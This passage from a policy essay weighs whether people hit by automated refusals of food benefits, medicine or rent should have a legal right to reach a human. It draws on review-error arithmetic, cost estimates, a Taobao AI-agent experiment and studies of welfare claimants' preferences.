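Whether review reduces the number of mistakes depends on three figures: the share of reviewed refusals that were wrong (w), the share of wrong refusals that the reviewer reverses (r), and the share of correct refusals that the reviewer reverses by mistake (f). Review helps if

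w × r > (1 − w) × f

which is the same as

w > f / (r + f)

If the reviewer reverses 60 percent of wrong refusals and 10 percent of correct ones, review reduces mistakes only when more than about 14 percent of the reviewed refusals were wrong. Huq may therefore be right about an accurate system where staff recheck every refusal.

Some government systems are very inaccurate. Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, which also favours audits over individual appeals, discusses Michigan's unemployment fraud software. About 85 percent of the 40,195 claims that the software alone labelled fraudulent were not. When staff worked with the software, about 44 percent of the accusations were still false. The essay fairly describes this as not much better than flipping a coin, but it is about half the error rate of the software alone. The two sets of cases may have differed, so the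 staff might not explain the whole improvement.

The formula also gives every mistake equal weight. If wrongly refusing someone is three times as bad as wrongly paying someone, the threshold becomes f / (3r + f), or about 5 percent in this example. The right multiple is debatable, but it should be well above one when a refusal leaves someone without food or insulin.

Huq proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" instead. At a minimum, the system would have to avoid flawed training data, meet the industry's normal standards of performance, and respect due process, privacy and equality. Under the Psyche essay's proposal, mandatory audits or an ombudsman would enforce this right. Unlike individual review, an audit can help people who never complain. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* describes Huq's aim as better decisions, whether people or machines make them.

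Applying this argument to food, medicine and rent raises three problems. First, Huq's evidence, like Green's, is mostly about predictions, which are harder to review than a fact such as whose wages are on file. Second, Huq argues that a reviewer has little to add when the law lists the relevant facts in advance. That is true when the caller wants the agency to consider something the law excludes, but a reviewer can still help when one of the listed facts is wrong. Third, Huq acknowledges that official records can be badly flawed and that agencies may have a financial reason not to fix them.

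Individual complaints can also improve the system. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* notes that a challenge to one decision can uncover an error that affects many people, and that fixing it can save money. An auditor might not know to check for a stranger's wages in a recipient's record until several callers have reported the problem.

Many people also lose benefits without any prediction going wrong. Missouri's software correctly calculated that 30 days had passed. An audit could have shown that the 30-day rule was cutting off people who had tried to call, and changing the rule would have helped more applicants than answering Denise Davis's calls. But Davis needed food sooner than an auditor could have finished.

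Huq also accepts that machines should not make decisions when the data are inadequate or when the decision involves moral judgment. By that standard, a human should probably decide whether an excuse is good enough.

### Whether the persistent gain most

A right to ask for a person could widen inequality, because people with time, confidence and a good phone plan are more likely to get through and keep arguing. The Psyche essay describes a similar problem with exam grades predicted by an algorithm. If wealthy parents appeal more often, they will correct more of the mistakes against their own children and may win some higher grades that the children did not earn.

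Without such a right, the gap could be even wider. Levesque (2024) uses the term "analog privilege" for a system in which elites get human attention while everyone else gets automated approximations. A landlord's biggest commercial tenant probably has an account manager, and a patient with money can hire someone to argue with the insurer. A general right at least gives everyone else access to a human, though it does not make them equally good at using that access.

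The law could also give groups the right to contest AI systems, as *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* recommends. A tenants' association could then challenge a screening formula for everyone, including applicants who never learned why a landlord refused them.

### Whether the money would come out of benefits

Huq relies on Judge Henry Friendly's old argument that every extra procedure uses limited resources, and that at some point its benefits no longer justify them. This argument applies more strongly to some of the programmes discussed here than to others.

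In SNAP, hiring interviewers does not reduce anyone's benefit, because the federal government currently pays the full benefits of everyone who qualifies. Since October 2026, states have had to pay three quarters of the administrative costs, up from half. The 150 extra interviewers Missouri said it needed would cost about $14 million a year, as much as average SNAP benefits for about 6,200 people. If better access allowed at least that many more eligible people to receive benefits all year, the added benefits would at least match the cost of the staff. Missouri would still have to raise its share, about $10.5 million, through taxes or take it from other services.

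Congress provides a limited amount of money for housing vouchers, and many eligible families never get one, so spending more on phone lines could mean housing fewer people. Insurers and landlords can pass their costs on through premiums and rents. InternetWorks, a group of online companies, warned that AB 1609 would lead to higher prices or fewer services.

InternetWorks also argued that the bill would discourage companies from offering useful AI, because giving a chatbot to even a few users could trigger expensive duties towards all of a company's users. This objection was out of date by the time the Senate committee printed it in June, because a company could no longer have avoided the duty by removing its chatbot.

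### AI agents compared with human ones

In July 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Federal Reserve conference that AI could do everything a customer support agent could, quickly and without mistakes. If that were true of benefits, a law requiring a reachable human would make the service worse.

The best comparison so far is a randomised experiment on Taobao, a shopping site owned by the Chinese company Alibaba, reported in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). It involved 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats in August 2024. One group handled every chat themselves. The other group supervised an AI agent that dealt with standard problems. These workers took over when the agent failed and handled the remaining chats as before.

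The AI agent shortened the chats it was eligible to handle and had little effect on whether customers came back about the same problem within seven days, but customers rated those chats substantially lower. Across all chats, speed improved and quality did not materially change, partly because supervisors could give more attention to the chats the AI did not handle.

Customers came back within a week after 43 percent of all the chats, most of which humans had handled. A second contact doesn't always mean that the first one failed, but at that rate it is hard to assume that a human will solve the problem.

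Workers preserved the quality of service when the AI passed them a chat because it could not solve the problem, but they did less well when it passed one on because the customer was already frustrated. With frustrated customers, they wrote fewer messages and were less active in looking for information or offering solutions. Taking over early worked better. A rule that makes callers argue with a chatbot before they can reach a person may therefore make that person less useful.

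The results are clearly of limited relevance to critical needs. A late parcel is easier to deal with than a dispute over household income, and fewer than 10 percent of Taobao's chats were suitable for the AI. However, AI agents have improved greatly since August 2024 and can probably do more now than they did in the experiment. There seems to be no similar trial in food benefits, medicine or rent.

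AI can also help the person who answers. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a customer support experiment in which AI suggestions helped new staff work more like the best ones, with faster responses and happier customers. Results were mixed in telemarketing, where less skilled agents reported stress and lower morale. An agency could give its staff AI suggestions and still satisfy a law that requires a human.

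### What claimants prefer

Customers in surveys are fairly negative about automation. The California Senate Judiciary Committee cites a Data for Progress study in which 70 percent of Americans found automated phone systems frustrating. It also cites a company survey in which 57 percent thought companies used AI assistants mainly to save money or cut jobs. Neither result shows how people would feel about an AI agent that quickly restored their benefits.

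*Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) reports three studies with 3,249 people in the US and UK. In the first two, participants chose between having welfare claims decided by a public servant or by an AI program that was faster but wrongly rejected more people. For each week saved, Americans would accept an average of 2.4 percentage points more wrongful rejections, and British participants would accept 5.

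People who claimed benefits were less willing to let AI decide, scoring about six points lower than other people on a scale of 0 to 100 in both countries. In a further US study comparing different AI programs, claimants gave speed about half as much weight as non-claimants did. This is surprising because claimants have the most to lose from a delay, though they are also the people a wrongful rejection would hurt.

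Non-claimants overestimated how willing claimants were to accept AI, even when paid for accurate guesses. A legislature made up mostly of people who have never claimed benefits could easily make the same mistake.

British participants slightly preferred humans even when the AI was just as fast and accurate, which suggests that some of the preference is unrelated to performance. But telling them that people could appeal against a wrongful rejection made no significant difference to their choices, perhaps because they did not think an appeal would help much. This is evidence against using a right to human review to make people comfortable with an automated system. The studies used hypothetical decisions and did not cover phone calls, so they cannot show how long claimants would wait for a person.

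### Alternatives to a mandate

A law could set a standard for results. The Reason Foundation argues that such a standard would stay relevant as AI improves, because it applies whether a person or a machine solves the problem. For example, a state might have to fix 95 percent of food-card failures within three days of the first attempt to report them. People whose cards still did not work after three days would need another protection, such as a right to reach a person.

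If a programme can manage without an interview or renewal, removing it is better than answering calls about it. Los Angeles County denied a third of its SNAP applications over missed interviews, and dropping the interview would remove that reason for denial. However, federal rules require SNAP interviews, and a good interviewer can find a deduction that the household forgot to claim. With less checking, states might also make more payment errors, for which they may soon have to pay.

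Automatic continuation would extend continued benefits to people who miss a renewal. Suppose 1,000 people miss it and 70 percent still qualify. Paying all of them for one more month at the average rate would cost about $188,000, with $132,000 going to eligible people and $56,000 to ineligible ones. The extra month would give the agency time to reach people who missed the renewal, but it would not help new applicants.

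Independent navigators, who help people deal with an agency but do not work for it, would reduce the advantage that persistent people have. *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* is based on interviews about a system for detecting illegal holiday lets. The 21 participants, who had rented out their homes, wanted help understanding and challenging decisions. Monica Douglas got her flat after a housing group helped with her appeal. But navigators need someone inside the organisation to contact. The Missouri plaintiffs' lawyers could get interviews for people because the department had agreed to act on the names they sent.

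The most promising alternative may be an AI agent that can restore benefits but not refuse them. It could answer at any hour, pause an automatic denial and record an appeal. A mistaken pause would usually cost little. Civil servants would still have to make the final decision on eligibility. Some people would learn what to say to get a pause, so the agency might allow one automatic pause per case and have staff check any further requests.

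AB 1609 would count a person who could only read the caller's file as a customer service agent, but not an AI agent that could stop the harm. A law for critical needs should avoid that result. It could let an organisation use AI to respond first if the AI can stop the harm immediately, and require a person when the AI cannot or when the caller asks for one.

### Facts that would decide between them

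| Fact to establish | Result that favours requiring a human | Result that favours an alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Problems fixed before the harm occurs | Humans fix more, counting callers who give up | An AI agent with the same powers fixes as many or more |
| Wrong refusals among cases people challenge | Well above the break-even share | Below it, even after giving extra weight to wrongful refusals |
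| Who gets help | People with disabilities, little English or no internet do better with a person | They do as well with AI or a navigator |
| Why people call | Individual circumstances | The same faulty rule, notice or renewal form |
| Effect on other services | New money pays for the staff | The staff come from work that helps more people |

A state could settle the first of these with a randomised trial. Some callers would reach a caseworker, and others an AI agent with the same power to pause a denial. Both groups would be able to ask for a person, and the state would count how many had food in time. For the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, the number of callers needed in each group is roughly

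n = 16 × q × (1 − q) / d²

q is the average share of problems solved in the two groups, and d is the difference the state wants to be able to detect. To tell 80 percent from 85 percent, n is about 920, or 1,850 callers altogether. Missouri's busiest centre received more calls than that on an average day.
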